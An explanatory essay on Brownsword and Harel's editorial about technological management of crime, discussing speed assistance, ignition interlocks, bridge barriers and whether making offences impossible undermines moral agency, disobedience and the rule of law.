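# Roger Brownsword and Alon Harel on criminal justice and smart machines

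## What did Brownsword and Harel write, and what is technological management of crime?

*Law, liberty and technology* is a 2019 essay about what happens to criminal justice when computers can predict crime and engineers can make some crimes impossible to commit. The legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Alon Harel wrote it as the editorial to a special issue of the *International Journal of Law in Context*. Brownsword, of King's College London and Bournemouth University, had by then written for well over a decade about regulators who use technology instead of rules, notably in the books *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution* (2008) and *Law, Technology, and Society* (2019). Harel, of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, works on the theory of criminal law and the state. In *The duty to criminalize* (2015), he treated criminal prohibitions as more than a means of containing bad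 behaviour. He and Avihay Dorfman have also argued against handing public decisions to private bodies.

The editorial is nineteen pages long, including references. It is meant to open a discussion and introduce six articles, so it consists largely of questions, and many of its claims belong to the contributors. The whole issue is about a two-step strategy of crime control, in which smart machines assess the risk that people pose and technology then contains that risk. Brownsword and Harel use "smart machines" to mean computer systems with great processing power that learn from data. They ask how such a strategy fits with liberty and with the rule of law, the ideal that public, intelligible and challengeable standards confine power. In a post for the publisher, *A Special Issue of the IJLIC on Law, Liberty and Technology*, Brownsword asked more bluntly whether it is acceptable to use these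 tools if they actually work.

The six articles address that question in different parts of the criminal justice system. Vincent Chiao's *Fairness, accountability and transparency* compares algorithms with the human decision-makers they might help or replace. Ben Bowling and Shruti Iyer's *Automated policing* is about the video cameras that police officers wear. Orla Lynskey's *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* examines how far European law protects people from predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crimes and offenders. In *Policing the smart city*, Elizabeth Joh imagines cities with policing built into their streets and vehicles. *Regulating terrorist content on social media*, by Macdonald, Correia and Watkin (2019), covers the automated removal of terrorist material by private companies. In the last article, *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling,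 smart prediction*, Deryck Beyleveld and Brownsword ask whether the moral principles that limit punishment should also limit prevention.

### Two disruptions of law

Brownsword and Harel say that new technology disrupts the law in two ways. The older one began with industrialisation, and it makes people doubt whether the existing rules are good enough, either because a rule no longer suits current conditions or because there is no rule at all.

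Their main illustration comes from Francis Sayre, an American legal scholar who wrote in 1933 about offences that need no proof of intent. Criminal law had traditionally required prosecutors to prove a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which depended on what the accused meant or knew. From the middle of the nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States dropped that requirement for what lawyers came to call "public welfare" offences. A merchant who sold adulterated food was guilty even if he did not know it was adulterated, and the owner of a vehicle with broken lights was guilty even if he did not know they were broken. Sayre tied the change to fast cars, modern factories and skyscrapers, each of which needed its own kind of regulation. Brownsword and Harel regard most of these offences as little more than a tax on business, but the offences split criminal law between punishing culpable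 wrongs and managing risk.

Later inventions exposed gaps in the law, and legislators had to write new law for in vitro fertilisation, human cloning, cybercrime and the processing of personal data. They reasoned differently from judges. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) calls the judges' outlook "coherentist", because a judge tries to fit a new thing into existing legal categories. He calls the legislators' outlook "regulatory-instrumentalist", because they pick a goal and ask what will achieve it. Someone who values rules only for their results has no particular reason to use rules rather than other means.

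In this second disruption, rules are no longer the obvious tool. Brownsword's example is the drone sighting that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Some people saw a defect in the law and demanded better rules, and the government announced new police powers and a wider no-fly zone around airports. Others no longer looked to the law for the answer and wanted a technical fix, ideally one that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone near a runway.

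In their editorial, Brownsword and Harel describe this contrast in terms borrowed from Lawrence Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). On the "East coast", home of the legislators in Washington, order depends on rules that people can choose to obey or break. On the "West coast", home of the software industry, it depends on design, and designers determine what people can do. Sayre's offences were new, but they still belonged to the East coast model because merchants could break the rules.

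Brownsword and Harel concede that the West coast way of thinking is arguably as old as the lock on a door, but they find the range of instruments new. A lock protects a target. Regulators can now also disable the would-be offender by building limits into products, places or even people, and automation can remove human beings from the activity altogether. If nobody objects to an ordinary lock, then physical prevention cannot be objectionable in itself, and a critic has to say which uses of it are objectionable and why.

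### What counts as technological management

Brownsword and Harel call the West coast method technological management. The fullest definition is in a footnote to the article by Beyleveld and Brownsword. Technological management uses technologies that involve "the design of products, places or persons, or the automation of processes" to manage people's practical options. It may have either of two aims. One is to force or exclude an action that would otherwise be subject only to a rule, as when a digital lock keeps out unauthorised users. The other is to exclude the human beings who would otherwise take part in the activity, as in a transport system with no human operator.

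The word "practical" matters because people can still do what the law prohibits if they are willing to risk the penalty. Technological management makes an act impossible, whether or not the law prohibits it.

Supermarket trolleys, one of the editorial's examples, show the difference. Suppose a shop keeps losing its trolleys. The manager could put up a sign forbidding customers to take them off the site, install cameras so that thieves would expect to be caught, or buy software that uses past losses to pick out customers for a guard to follow. She could also fit wheels that lock at the edge of the car park. Only the locking wheels are technological management. The sign and the cameras leave customers able to push a trolley home, and the software stops nobody until a person acts on its output.

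The customer also learns something different from each measure. She learns from the sign that she ought not to take the trolley, from the camera that she may be punished for taking it, and from the wheels that she cannot take it. Brownsword and Harel call this the regulatory signal, and much of their unease about technological management concerns the change from "ought not" to "cannot". Surveillance worries them less. Cameras and DNA profiling make self-interested reasons for obedience more prominent and may crowd out moral ones, but the rule still exists and people can still choose whether to obey it.

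The editorial treats surveillance, prediction and technological management together because a police force or a city might well combine them, but they can also be used separately. The locking wheels treat every customer alike and don't depend on a forecast about anyone. A risk score singles out an individual, perhaps wrongly, and does not prevent anything by itself. If someone distrusts predictions about individuals, that alone is no reason to object to the wheels, while someone who thinks people should be free to do wrong may object to the wheels but not to the score.

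### Speeding, by degrees

Road traffic shows how one kind of regulation can gradually become another. Brownsword and Harel quote the criminologist Pat O'Malley, who in 2013 set out several degrees of technological control over speed. In the mildest, a device warns drivers that they are over the limit. In a more aggressive one, if drivers ignore the warning, the car reports them to a central registry, including how far over the limit they went and for what distance. In the last, a remote system disables the car or controls its brakes or accelerator to keep it within the limit. O'Malley called this final step a leap "from perfect detection to perfect prevention".

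Technological management, as Beyleveld and Brownsword define it, also begins at the leap. The warning supports a rule with information and the report supports it with surveillance, but the driver can still speed in both cases. Brownsword and Harel add a further stage, the autonomous vehicle, whose software sets the speed. This meets the second aim in the definition because there is no longer a driver who could obey or disobey the rule.

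In *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the European Parliament and Council have since required motor vehicles to carry a version of this technology called intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs, digital maps or both and responds when the driver goes too fast. The requirement has covered new types of vehicle since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Brownsword, writing while the measure was still a proposal, treated it as a case of technological management, with devices that would "ensure" compliance with speed limits. The law as adopted is much softer, because drivers must be able to switch the system off and it must not affect their ability to exceed the speed it prompts.

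The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires every system to display the speed limit and lets the manufacturer choose between a warning and a speed control function. The warning may be a flashing symbol with a sound, a flashing symbol with a vibrating or stiffening accelerator pedal, or a stiffening pedal alone. The sound may last no longer than five seconds, to limit annoyance to the driver. Speed control starts cutting engine power within a second and a half of the car passing the limit. The driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder, and a system may require flooring the pedal only if the driver chooses that stricter setting. The driver can also turn the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

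The Commission deliberately left out O'Malley's middle degree, the report to a registry. It barred the speed assistance system from continuously recording speeding incidents, and from keeping or transmitting data about them, beyond what the system itself or other vehicle-approval law requires. New vehicles carry a separate crash recorder, but the European Parliament and Council forbade it to store anything that could identify the individual vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may use its data only for accident research and analysis. Manufacturers had to supply figures on how often drivers switched speed assistance off or overrode it, but those figures describe drivers in general, so the police can't use them to fine anyone.

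So a car that only warns the driver is at the bottom of O'Malley's scale. A car with speed control is between the bottom and the top, because it detects the limit and cuts engine power, as a true speed limiter would, but lets the driver override it by pressing the accelerator. Neither is technological management in the strict sense, because drivers can still speed. Mechanically, a car with speed control would need little more than the removal of the override to qualify, but the law currently forbids removing it.

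Another reason to let drivers override the system is that it can misidentify the speed limit. To gain approval, a system must identify the correct limit over only 90 per cent of the distance in a road test, and 80 per cent on any one type of road. A car that always enforced its own reading could pass that test and still hold people to the wrong speed for miles. The Commission therefore left drivers responsible for obeying the real limit, whatever the display shows.

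An earlier device did cross the line, and its rejection shows that large expected benefits do not guarantee that a country will move West. In the 1970s American regulators favoured an interlock that would immobilise a car unless its occupants fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Brownsword, drawing on a history by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, recounts that Congress rejected it in 1974 because legislators saw the car as a private space and the interlock as an intrusion by "big brother".

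### Four shifts

Brownsword and Harel arrange the six articles around four movements within the general drift from East to West. In the first, technology moves from assisting professionals to replacing them. Chiao had proposed in 2018 that software might assist judges by showing them the normal sentence for a given kind of case. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also tried to limit technology to assistance in 2016, when it allowed a sentencing judge to consider a computer's risk score but not to treat it as decisive.

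The second movement is from manual to automated processes. Bowling and Iyer see body-worn cameras as a possible step towards merging surveillance, investigation, the testing of evidence and the judgment of guilt into one technical operation, although a police officer still decides when to switch the camera on. The third removes humans from the decision, so that nobody shares in making it or can overrule the machine. European data protection law offers some protection against this, but Brownsword and Harel doubt that officials will often contradict a machine with a better record than their own.

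The fourth runs from punitive justice, in which the state responds to crimes already committed, to preventive justice, in which it acts beforehand. Brownsword and Harel grant that prevention seems better at first. Their counterexample comes from Nick Harkaway's novel *Gnomon*, in which citizens vote on a bill to implant permanent remote access in the skulls of habitual criminals. Such a measure might be effective, but they expect anyone with liberal values to reject it. The move to the West coast is complete when machines have replaced people, no human remains in the loop, and the machines work preventively. Brownsword and Harel ask how far in that direction a community wishes to go, and do not present the outcome as inevitable.

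The first three movements are hard to keep apart, and body-worn cameras appear in the editorial's discussion of all three. The fourth is more clearly independent. A speed camera that issues fines without human help is highly automated, but the fines still come after the offence. European speed control is also automated and works before the offence is complete, but it keeps a human in the loop. That human is the driver, whose conduct the law is trying to control, and she can overrule the machine without anyone's permission.

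## What is lost when an offence becomes impossible to commit?

Brownsword and Harel accept that smart machines could make roads and workplaces safer, and ask why anyone should hesitate to use reliable ones. They answer with five arguments about what a community might lose, most of them tentative and several taken from other writers. Speeding and assault make good test cases because officials could have set a different speed limit, whereas assault is wrong whatever the law says. It also matters whether the legislature repeals a prohibition or leaves it in force once a device has made the offence impossible.

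### From "ought not" to "cannot"

Brownsword and Harel's first argument is that if devices replace prohibitions, the regulatory signal changes and the state stops telling its citizens what is wrong. Their example is a digital product that the buyer cannot copy. A buyer who tries and fails does not learn that copying is illegal or that it breaches her licence, and she may think the file is faulty.

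The American law professor Rich draws the same contrast between "shouldn't" and "can't" in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). He writes about "impossibility structures", government mandates that aim to make a crime effectively impossible for everyone, not only for people whom a court has found dangerous. But he also shows why the state need not choose between a rule and a device, just as a shop can put up a sign and also fit locking wheels to its trolleys. No device works perfectly, so the conduct must remain a crime if the state is to punish people who get round the device.

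Keeping the rule does not entirely solve the problem, because people may forget a rule that hardly anyone can break. Rich warns that police may move their resources elsewhere as an offence becomes rare. The few people who can still commit it, probably the most determined, would then run little risk of punishment. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, think that a community can maintain its sense of obligation with effort. Assault should require the least effort, since children learn not to hit each other long before they know of any law against it. Nobody learns a speed limit independently of the law. If every car stopped accelerating at the limit, drivers could easily stop checking what it was, which would matter when they drove an older car that could exceed it.

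### Learning to do right

Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill have mostly worried about laws that threaten penalties. Brownsword and Harel urge them to watch instead for designs that "eliminate our practical options". Liberty in this sense is the practical option of doing either right or wrong, and technological management takes that option away.

The second argument is that the option of doing wrong might be worth having. A community with moral aspirations wants its members to do right because it is right. People come to act this way by making choices and answering for them in public, which they can do only where wrongdoing is possible. Such a community may therefore want to leave even some serious matters to rules, although a device that blocked the offence would prevent more harm.

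Beyleveld and Brownsword illustrate the danger with a thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that the citizens hardly ever do wrong and are mostly unaware of what the laws require. They behave well but cannot explain why their actions are good, and Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that we cannot treat them as moral beings. But the example depends heavily on the Athenians' ignorance. If a driver's car cannot exceed twenty miles an hour outside a school and she knows the reason for the limit, she can explain it as well as a driver who slows down by choice.

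How much people would lose also depends on why they obey the law now. Those who obey on principle would lose the chance to show that they do. They might also, in time, stop seeing obedience as a moral matter, which Beyleveld and Brownsword consider the more serious loss. Other people would offend whenever they stood to gain. Stopping them seems good, but the community may then never discover that they needed moral education.

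The case for leaving room to do wrong is weakest for violence. Someone who cannot stab people can still cheat, humiliate or neglect them, so he still has plenty of chances to learn decency. The argument becomes stronger only as devices take over more of ordinary life. Leaving people able to commit violence also puts others in danger. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss the 2017 attacks in which men drove vehicles into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge and London Bridge, and they count concrete barriers along the pavement as technological management. Pedestrians are unlikely to accept the risk of being hit for the sake of drivers' moral development. A court can reason with an attacker afterwards, but Beyleveld and Brownsword remark that this may be "too little too late".

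Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* defends the value of choice without claiming any right to do wrong. It grants that a government with a just legal code could rightly enforce it perfectly, but objects that people who obey out of fear of constant enforcement will not become virtuous. That is a good objection to perfect detection. However, a barrier does not frighten anyone into obedience, and a driver who would never have mounted the pavement is just as virtuous after the barrier goes up.

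### Disobedience

Brownsword and Harel's third argument is that perfect prevention stops even the offences people commit for reasons that others later come to admire. They have in mind civil disobedience, which is open law-breaking as a political act, and conscientious objection, in which people refuse to do what they believe is wrong. Their lighter example is graffiti. Many people who want graffiti to remain a crime would still be sorry never to have seen the work of the street artist Banksy, though the owner of a painted wall may disagree. If graffiti should remain a crime, the example supports only a law that people sometimes get away with breaking, not a right to paint.

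Beyleveld and Brownsword take a more serious example from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Morozov points out that the driver asked her to move only because he could not predict how many white passengers would need seats, and had to adjust the sections as the bus filled. Parks was sitting in an area that had just become white-only. A bus with sensors and facial recognition would have prevented the confrontation by refusing her entry or putting her in the section for Black passengers from the start. In Morozov's view, laws that people can disobey leave room for friction, which leads to conflict and then to change.

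Keeping the prohibition in force does not help in this case, because the prohibition was itself unjust and the sensors would have enforced it. Preventing the offence would not have protected a victim either, since nobody else had a just claim to Parks's seat. A defender of the device might reply that people could still protest lawfully, as Black residents of Montgomery did when they boycotted the buses for more than a year. But they began the boycott in response to Parks's arrest, which the sensors would have prevented.

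Disobedience has also given people a way to challenge laws in court. Rich recalls that Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions. The Supreme Court struck down Texas's laws against flag burning and private homosexual conduct after people convicted under those laws challenged them. A state could partly make up for this loss by letting people challenge a device in court without first breaking a law, although that would attract less public attention than an arrest.

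This argument has little force for assault, which hardly anyone defends as protest, or for speeding. It matters for offences such as trespass and refusing an official's order. Legislators who pass an unjust law seldom recognise it as unjust, and *Future Imperfect*, a book on technology and freedom, points out that better enforcement strengthens bad laws as well as good ones. It also notes that impossibility can restrain the state, as when encryption limits a government's control over its citizens. Someone who cares about liberty therefore has to ask whether a device removes options from citizens or from the state.

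### Evidence against bad rules

If half the drivers on a road break the speed limit, the limit may be too low. Brownsword and Harel's fourth argument is that a community can learn from frequent violations that a prohibition is too burdensome, and that forced compliance removes this way of learning.

In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) describes law as partly a model of how people behave and partly a target for how they should behave. If the gap between the two becomes too wide, people take the rules less seriously, but some gap is useful because noncompliance can show that a rule is no longer fair. Custers compares this with evolution, in which small deviations in DNA produce the variety from which the fittest survive. He concludes that to develop properly, legal systems need some room for disobedience or imperfect enforcement.

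The comparison leaves unclear how a community would tell a useful violation from a selfish one. People break unfair rules, but they also break fair ones that are inconvenient, and frequent assaults would not show that the law against assault is too strict. The argument is more plausible for speeding, where violations show how many drivers find a limit too low and accident figures show whether driving faster was dangerous.

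A community with speed limiters could find out what drivers think from surveys, complaints or a count of how often they press the accelerator against the limiter, like the override figures that European manufacturers had to supply. Officials could test whether a higher limit would be safe by raising it on a few roads and comparing the accidents. So a community could learn that a limit is wrong without any violations, but only if officials decided to look, whereas violations happen whether or not officials want to know.

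Perfect enforcement may even provoke debate. Rich suggests that people tolerate some criminal laws on the understanding that the state will not enforce them fully, and that they may resist once it can. The US Congress rejected the seat-belt interlock after a public outcry, which supports his view.

People complained about the interlock because they noticed it. Rich is more worried about restrictions that nobody notices. A criminal trial takes place in public, where people can argue about whether the law is just. When a device removes an option, the person affected may not know that the government is responsible, or that the option ever existed. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, gives the example of upload filters, which platforms use to keep illegal content from going online. The author of a blocked post may know it was blocked, but other people cannot read it and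 judge whether the filter was right.

In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier raise a related problem with directives that an AI system would issue for particular situations and enforce automatically. They doubt that anyone could find and understand all the directives relevant to a case in order to challenge them. Drivers can argue about a speed limit much more easily than they could about millions of separate directives, because they all face the same limit.

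### Condemnation and punishment

The fifth argument concerns blame. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff argued in 2010 that the state must hold people who commit serious public wrongs to account and condemn them. He called it a "subversion" of the criminal law to treat such a wrong as a mere breach of regulations with a penalty attached. Brownsword and Harel raise, but leave open, the question of whether a state also subverts the criminal law when it uses technology to prevent the wrong, since it then treats people as risks to manage.

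Duff's point may not extend so far. He was concerned with offenders who escape condemnation, and where a device works there is no completed offence. A victim has a grievance if her attacker receives the equivalent of a parking fine, but nobody has that grievance if the device prevents the attack. The state could still condemn people who try to commit an assault and fail. But Rich points out that failed attempts become harder to interpret, because an innocent person may rely on the device to keep her within the law. For example, a driver who floors the accelerator may be trusting the limiter to stop her from speeding.

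Brownsword and Harel also mention the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that punishment keeps "upright people" from becoming demoralised. They do not endorse this view, which they call somewhat vague. It is also fairly easy to answer, because law-abiding people may lose heart when crimes go unpunished but have no reason to if the crimes never happen.

Brownsword and Harel put more weight on the idea that a prohibition affects how people behave in other contexts. People may learn from a law against theft to respect property generally, and from a law against assault to be more sensitive to each other's welfare, but they would not learn this from devices that prevent theft and assault. Brownsword and Harel support this psychological claim with theory, not experiments. Rich expects prevention to reinforce norms to some extent, because once an act becomes rare, people may come to see it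 as "not done" and put pressure on the remaining offenders. However, he doubts that pressure to conform can fully replace moral teaching, and he finds it ironic that a more effective device leaves fewer offenders for the state to make an example of. Prevention also avoids some of the harms of punishment, since a person whom a device stops does not go to prison and her children do not lose a parent to it.

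Harel's *The Duty to Criminalize* gives a reason for keeping the prohibition that does not depend on psychology. He argues that the state must criminalize violations of the rights to life and liberty as well as effectively prevent them. If a country had no law against killing but nobody ever killed anyone, its people would be safe only because others happened not to kill them. In Harel's terms, they would still live "at the mercy" of others. He takes his motto from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that being tortured is terrible, but that also being "someone it was not wrong to torture" would be even worse. By the same reasoning, Harel argues that citizens are at the mercy of legislators who are free to abolish the prohibition, so the constitution should oblige legislators to keep it.

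If a device makes assault physically impossible, people are no longer at the mercy of potential attackers, but they are at the mercy of whoever runs the device and could switch it off. This dependence is a good reason to keep the law against assault, though a poor reason to keep a speed limit at a particular figure. It is no objection to the device, because a potential victim can consistently want both a law that makes attacking her wrong and a device that prevents it.

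### Is there a freedom to offend?

A community may have good reasons to leave some offences possible even if nobody has a right to commit them. Rich denies that such a legal right exists, and expects that a person who sued because a device had stopped her from committing a crime would almost certainly lose. But he finds that people want a "sporting chance" of getting away with minor offences, and some American jurisdictions have outlawed speed traps or red-light cameras. He connects this resentment with laws that forbid too much, or that forbid things the state should not treat as crimes. That seems a better reason to change those laws than to enforce them badly.

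Rich's main objection to perfect prevention, as summarised in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, concerns freedom of thought. Most familiar crimes, such as murder and robbery, require a guilty state of mind, and Rich argued that perfectly preventing them would threaten people's right to think freely, even about crime. He thought that technology could prevent strict-liability offences of the kind Sayre described, such as selling tainted drugs, without unduly burdening freedom. Brownsword and Harel also suggest that a technical fix looks most attractive for strict-liability offences, since lawmakers already feel a need to apologise for these offences.

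Rich's argument from freedom of thought is easiest to accept for drugs that suppress criminal desires. It also applies to devices that would have to detect an intention, because a machine cannot distinguish a thief from a borrower as easily as it can measure a car's speed. But many devices prevent intentional crimes without reading or altering minds. A concrete barrier, for example, stops a driver whether he is murderous or careless. Rich's argument therefore counts only against technology that reads or alters minds, although he opposed much more than that, namely the perfect prevention of "most offenses".

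Danny Rosenthal, who wrote in 2011 about "digital preemption", the programming of phones, browsers and other devices so that people cannot use them to break the law, doubts that it is fundamentally new. As Rich reports his view, it is a more effective version of familiar controls that make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, such as fitting steering locks to cars or closing roads to men looking for prostitutes. Rich replies that these controls work by persuading a rational offender that crime is a bad idea, while an impossibility structure simply stops her. With car theft the difference seems slight, since the owner does not care whether the thief gave up or failed. It matters much more for protest. Parks could decide that her protest was worth being arrested for, but on Morozov's automated bus she could not have reached the seat, however willing she was to be arrested.

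A German argument for a "right to violate the law" starts from advances in AI. Constitutional lawyers have often objected to mass enforcement because it burdens innocent people. In a 2006 decision on computerised searches for suspects, the German Constitutional Court considered whether a measure covered many people who had done nothing to prompt it. More accurate machines would burden fewer innocent people, which weakens this objection. Anyone who still wants to limit perfect enforcement therefore has to find some value in the possibility of violation itself. In December 2018, in a case about automatic number-plate checks, the court relied on the idea that members of a free community should not constantly have to account for their own righteousness. That principle would count against a car that tests its driver before every journey, but not against a concrete barrier, because drivers can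 pass it without proving anything about themselves.

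## When may a state make an offence impossible?

Brownsword and Harel leave this question open in their editorial. Beyleveld and Brownsword give the fullest answer in the special issue. They start from a worry raised by the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argued in 2007 that new tools for predicting crime were changing people's ideas of just punishment, when people ought to use a theory of just punishment to decide how to use the tools. Beyleveld and Brownsword want a theory that binds even people who care nothing for liberal values. They take it from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who published *Reason and Morality* in 1978.

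### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth begins with agents, meaning anyone who can act for a purpose. People's purposes differ and often conflict, but pursuing any purpose requires certain things, which Beyleveld and Brownsword call the generic conditions of agency. Their examples are life and the means to sustain it, accurate information about how to achieve one's purposes, and enough mental balance to try.

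The first stage of the argument concerns only an agent's own means and ends. Anyone who wants to achieve something ought to do what it requires or give it up, and an agent who denied this could not pursue anything. Since every purpose requires the generic conditions, each agent must think that she ought to defend her own generic conditions, unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act.

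In the second stage she claims a right to the generic conditions. She must hold that other people ought not to take them from her against her will, and that they ought to help her secure them if they can, when she wants help and cannot manage alone. In the third stage she has to grant the same rights to everyone else, because the argument applies to any agent. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the generic rights of others as well as their own. If he is right, any agent who rejects the principle contradicts herself.

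Many sceptics think the second stage does not follow from the first, because needing something does not obviously create a right to it. A tennis player may need the next point to stay in the match, but her opponent has no duty to let her win it. Others reject the move to the third stage. An agent might demand respect for her own life simply because it is hers, and accept that her neighbour will make the same demand, yet see no reason to give way to him. A third group suspects that the whole argument belongs to a particular culture.

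Beyleveld joined this debate in 1991 with a book defending Gewirth. He and Brownsword do not try to settle it, but they offer sceptics two other reasons to take the theory seriously. First, a person's existing moral views may already presuppose Gewirth's principle, in which case she must accept it or give up those views. Second, writers who did not draw on Gewirth have reached similar ideas. Vallor, for instance, rejects ethics founded on duty but points out that humanity cannot be a community if it no longer exists. These replies are weaker than the original argument, since the first applies only to people whose views presuppose the principle and the second shows agreement without proving the principle. But to justify barriers on a bridge, a state needs only the modest premise that it should protect people's lives.

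Beyleveld and Brownsword regard a violation of someone's generic rights as the central kind of crime. They think punishment is meant to denounce such crimes and treat deterrence as a welcome side effect. They think the state may also prevent crimes, provided that it follows the same moral principles. They note that Harel reaches a similar position from the opposite direction, since he thinks effective protection is not enough without public condemnation.

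### Three kinds of people

Beyleveld and Brownsword assess what a community would lose through technological management by considering its effect on three kinds of people. The first kind already obey the rules that protect the generic conditions. Those who obey on principle risk losing their sense that obedience is a moral matter, but those who obey out of long-term self-interest have less to lose. They threaten nobody, and the community had not persuaded them to obey for moral reasons before the technology was introduced.

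People of the second kind would offend whenever they saw a quick gain. A device that makes the offence impossible protects others from them, but it also hides their need for moral education.

People of the third kind usually comply but resist a particular measure on moral grounds, as Rosa Parks did. A device either makes them act against their conscience or leaves them unable to show that they object. Beyleveld and Brownsword think regulators should arguably keep to rules if a measure is "crazy", or if people reasonably disagree about whether it protects the generic conditions at all. They admit that real people do not fit neatly into these categories and may move between them, which makes the drawbacks of a measure hard to estimate.

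The potential victim has the most to gain, but she is not one of the three. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider her when they compare technological management with its alternatives. Suppose a man is thinking of driving into pedestrians on a bridge. The state could appeal to his conscience, threaten him with punishment or put a barrier along the pavement.

Moral persuasion shows the most respect for a driver who might attack pedestrians. Duff argued in 1986 that the state should treat even offenders as ends in themselves, but reasoning with an attacker at his trial or in prison comes too late to protect the pedestrians. Threats of punishment appeal to the driver's self-interest before he acts, but they may crowd out moral reasons, and they work only if he weighs the consequences as officials expect. An attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear a prison sentence. A barrier protects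 pedestrians whatever the driver is thinking, but it abandons any attempt to communicate with him.

The barrier also burdens other people very little, because drivers hardly ever have a good reason to be on the pavement. However, it blocks only one method of killing. The men who attacked London Bridge got out of their van and continued the attack with knives. Partial prevention can still save lives, and Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a report that automatic braking lessened the impact when an attacker drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016.

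### The three reservations

Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that nobody can say in advance which strategy or combination of strategies will best protect people while also helping a community live up to its moral aspirations. They would not reject technological management outright, or generally treat it as a last resort, but they have three reservations about it.

First, technological management must be compatible with the rule of law, which for Brownsword and Harel includes the particular community's values as well as the generic conditions that all communities need. If a community regards technological management as a last resort, its officials should respect that, as long as the generic conditions remain safe. The American rejection of the seat-belt interlock in 1974 could be an example. Gewirth's theory helps explain why a community may refuse an interlock more easily than a bridge barrier.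 The rights in his theory protect people from what happens to them against their will, so a driver may decline protection for her own life but not for a pedestrian's.

The second reservation is that technological management should probably be a last resort in moral disputes where people can reasonably doubt that a measure protects the generic conditions. The third is that people must be able to see the moral reason for the device. Otherwise they may forget why their options are limited and lose skills they used to have.

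People who reject Gewirth can accept all three reservations. They can still believe in the rule of law, and if they want people to behave well where there is no device, they have a reason to keep the moral point of devices visible. Beyleveld and Brownsword themselves say that a state with at least a formal commitment to human rights has no urgent need to defend them philosophically. Gewirth matters when someone asks why a community should ever give up a device that would do more good than harm. A utilitarian, who judges measures by their total consequences, could treat the reservations as useful rules of thumb and drop them whenever using the device would have better consequences overall.

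Gewirth's theory also makes the second reservation easier to apply. Nearly every law has opponents, and if every moral objection counted, the state could hardly install anything. Beyleveld and Brownsword can ask instead whether there is reasonable doubt that the measure protects what every agent needs. The bridge barrier passes that test and the automated segregated bus fails it. Using a list of human rights would lead to the same results in these two cases, but people would first have to agree on what belongs on the list.

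### Should a car refuse a drunk driver?

Drink-driving looks like a good candidate for technological management because it endangers other people's lives and few people defend it on moral grounds. Rich used it in 2013 as his test case for whether the state should make a crime impossible. He examined the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a programme that the American government and car makers began in 2008. Its engineers are trying to build sensors that measure alcohol in the driver's breath, or through her skin, without her having to do anything special. Rich supposed that the government would require the system in every new car and that it would work well but not perfectly.

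He expected such a system to save lives and avoid much of the cost of policing and punishment. American police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010, and even a first arrest could cost a driver over $10,000. The police could also give up roadside checkpoints, which delay many sober people and, according to critics, affect poor and minority neighbourhoods most. In one Supreme Court case, an expert testified that police at checkpoints generally arrest about one per cent of the drivers they stop.

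Rich gave little weight to the freedom to drive drunk, but he saw a difficulty near the legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. Nearly 10,000 deaths in 2010 involved drivers over the limit, and more than 6,000 of those involved drivers above 0.15. Juries often sympathise with drivers barely over the limit, and some studies have found that using a phone at the wheel is more dangerous than driving at that level. The moral dispute is therefore about where the limit should be, not about whether the state may stop drunk drivers. A community that took the second reservation seriously could set the device to block only drivers well above the limit and leave the rest to the police.

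Rich recommended the opposite. He would set the device slightly below the limit, so that it let through as few drunk drivers as possible and its errors fell mostly on people who had been drinking. He acknowledged that this reverses the old maxim that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person, but argued that a blocked journey does far less harm than a criminal punishment. That argument is reasonable when the driver has had three glasses of wine and can call a taxi, but much less so when a faulty sensor keeps a sober person from work or a doctor.

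Rich gave the example of a man over the alcohol limit who is the only person available to drive his wife to hospital when she is in labour. An emergency override would help him, but many drunk people would misuse it, because alcohol impairs the judgment they would need to decide whether the emergency was real. European speed control can leave the final decision to the driver because she is presumably sober. Rich thought that even an override that alerted the police would create too much work and danger, though he did not consider his arguments conclusive.

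Privacy conflicts with the driver's ability to challenge the device. Rich thought a hearing before each refusal would make the system useless, but that a driver it wrongly stopped should have some remedy afterwards. To make that remedy possible, the car must keep a record of its measurements, which could reveal her drinking habits even if she never broke the law. Insurers and advertisers would want that record. A state that cares about the rule of law would therefore have to keep enough data for a driver to prove a mistake and strictly limit who else could use it.

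Rich also expected some people to switch to other drugs that the sensor could not detect, but he thought this increase would be small compared with the fall in drunk driving. He did not think the device would stop the community from teaching that drunk driving is wrong. Some drunk drivers would still get past the sensor, and courts would still punish people for driving on other drugs.

### What ignition interlocks can show

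A cruder device, the ignition interlock, is already in use. It is a breathalyser connected to the engine, and the driver has to blow into it before the car will start. American courts order many convicted drunk drivers to install one. Walford (2026), in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, reports that the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving counts 5.7 million blocked starts since 2006, including more than 336,000 in 2025.

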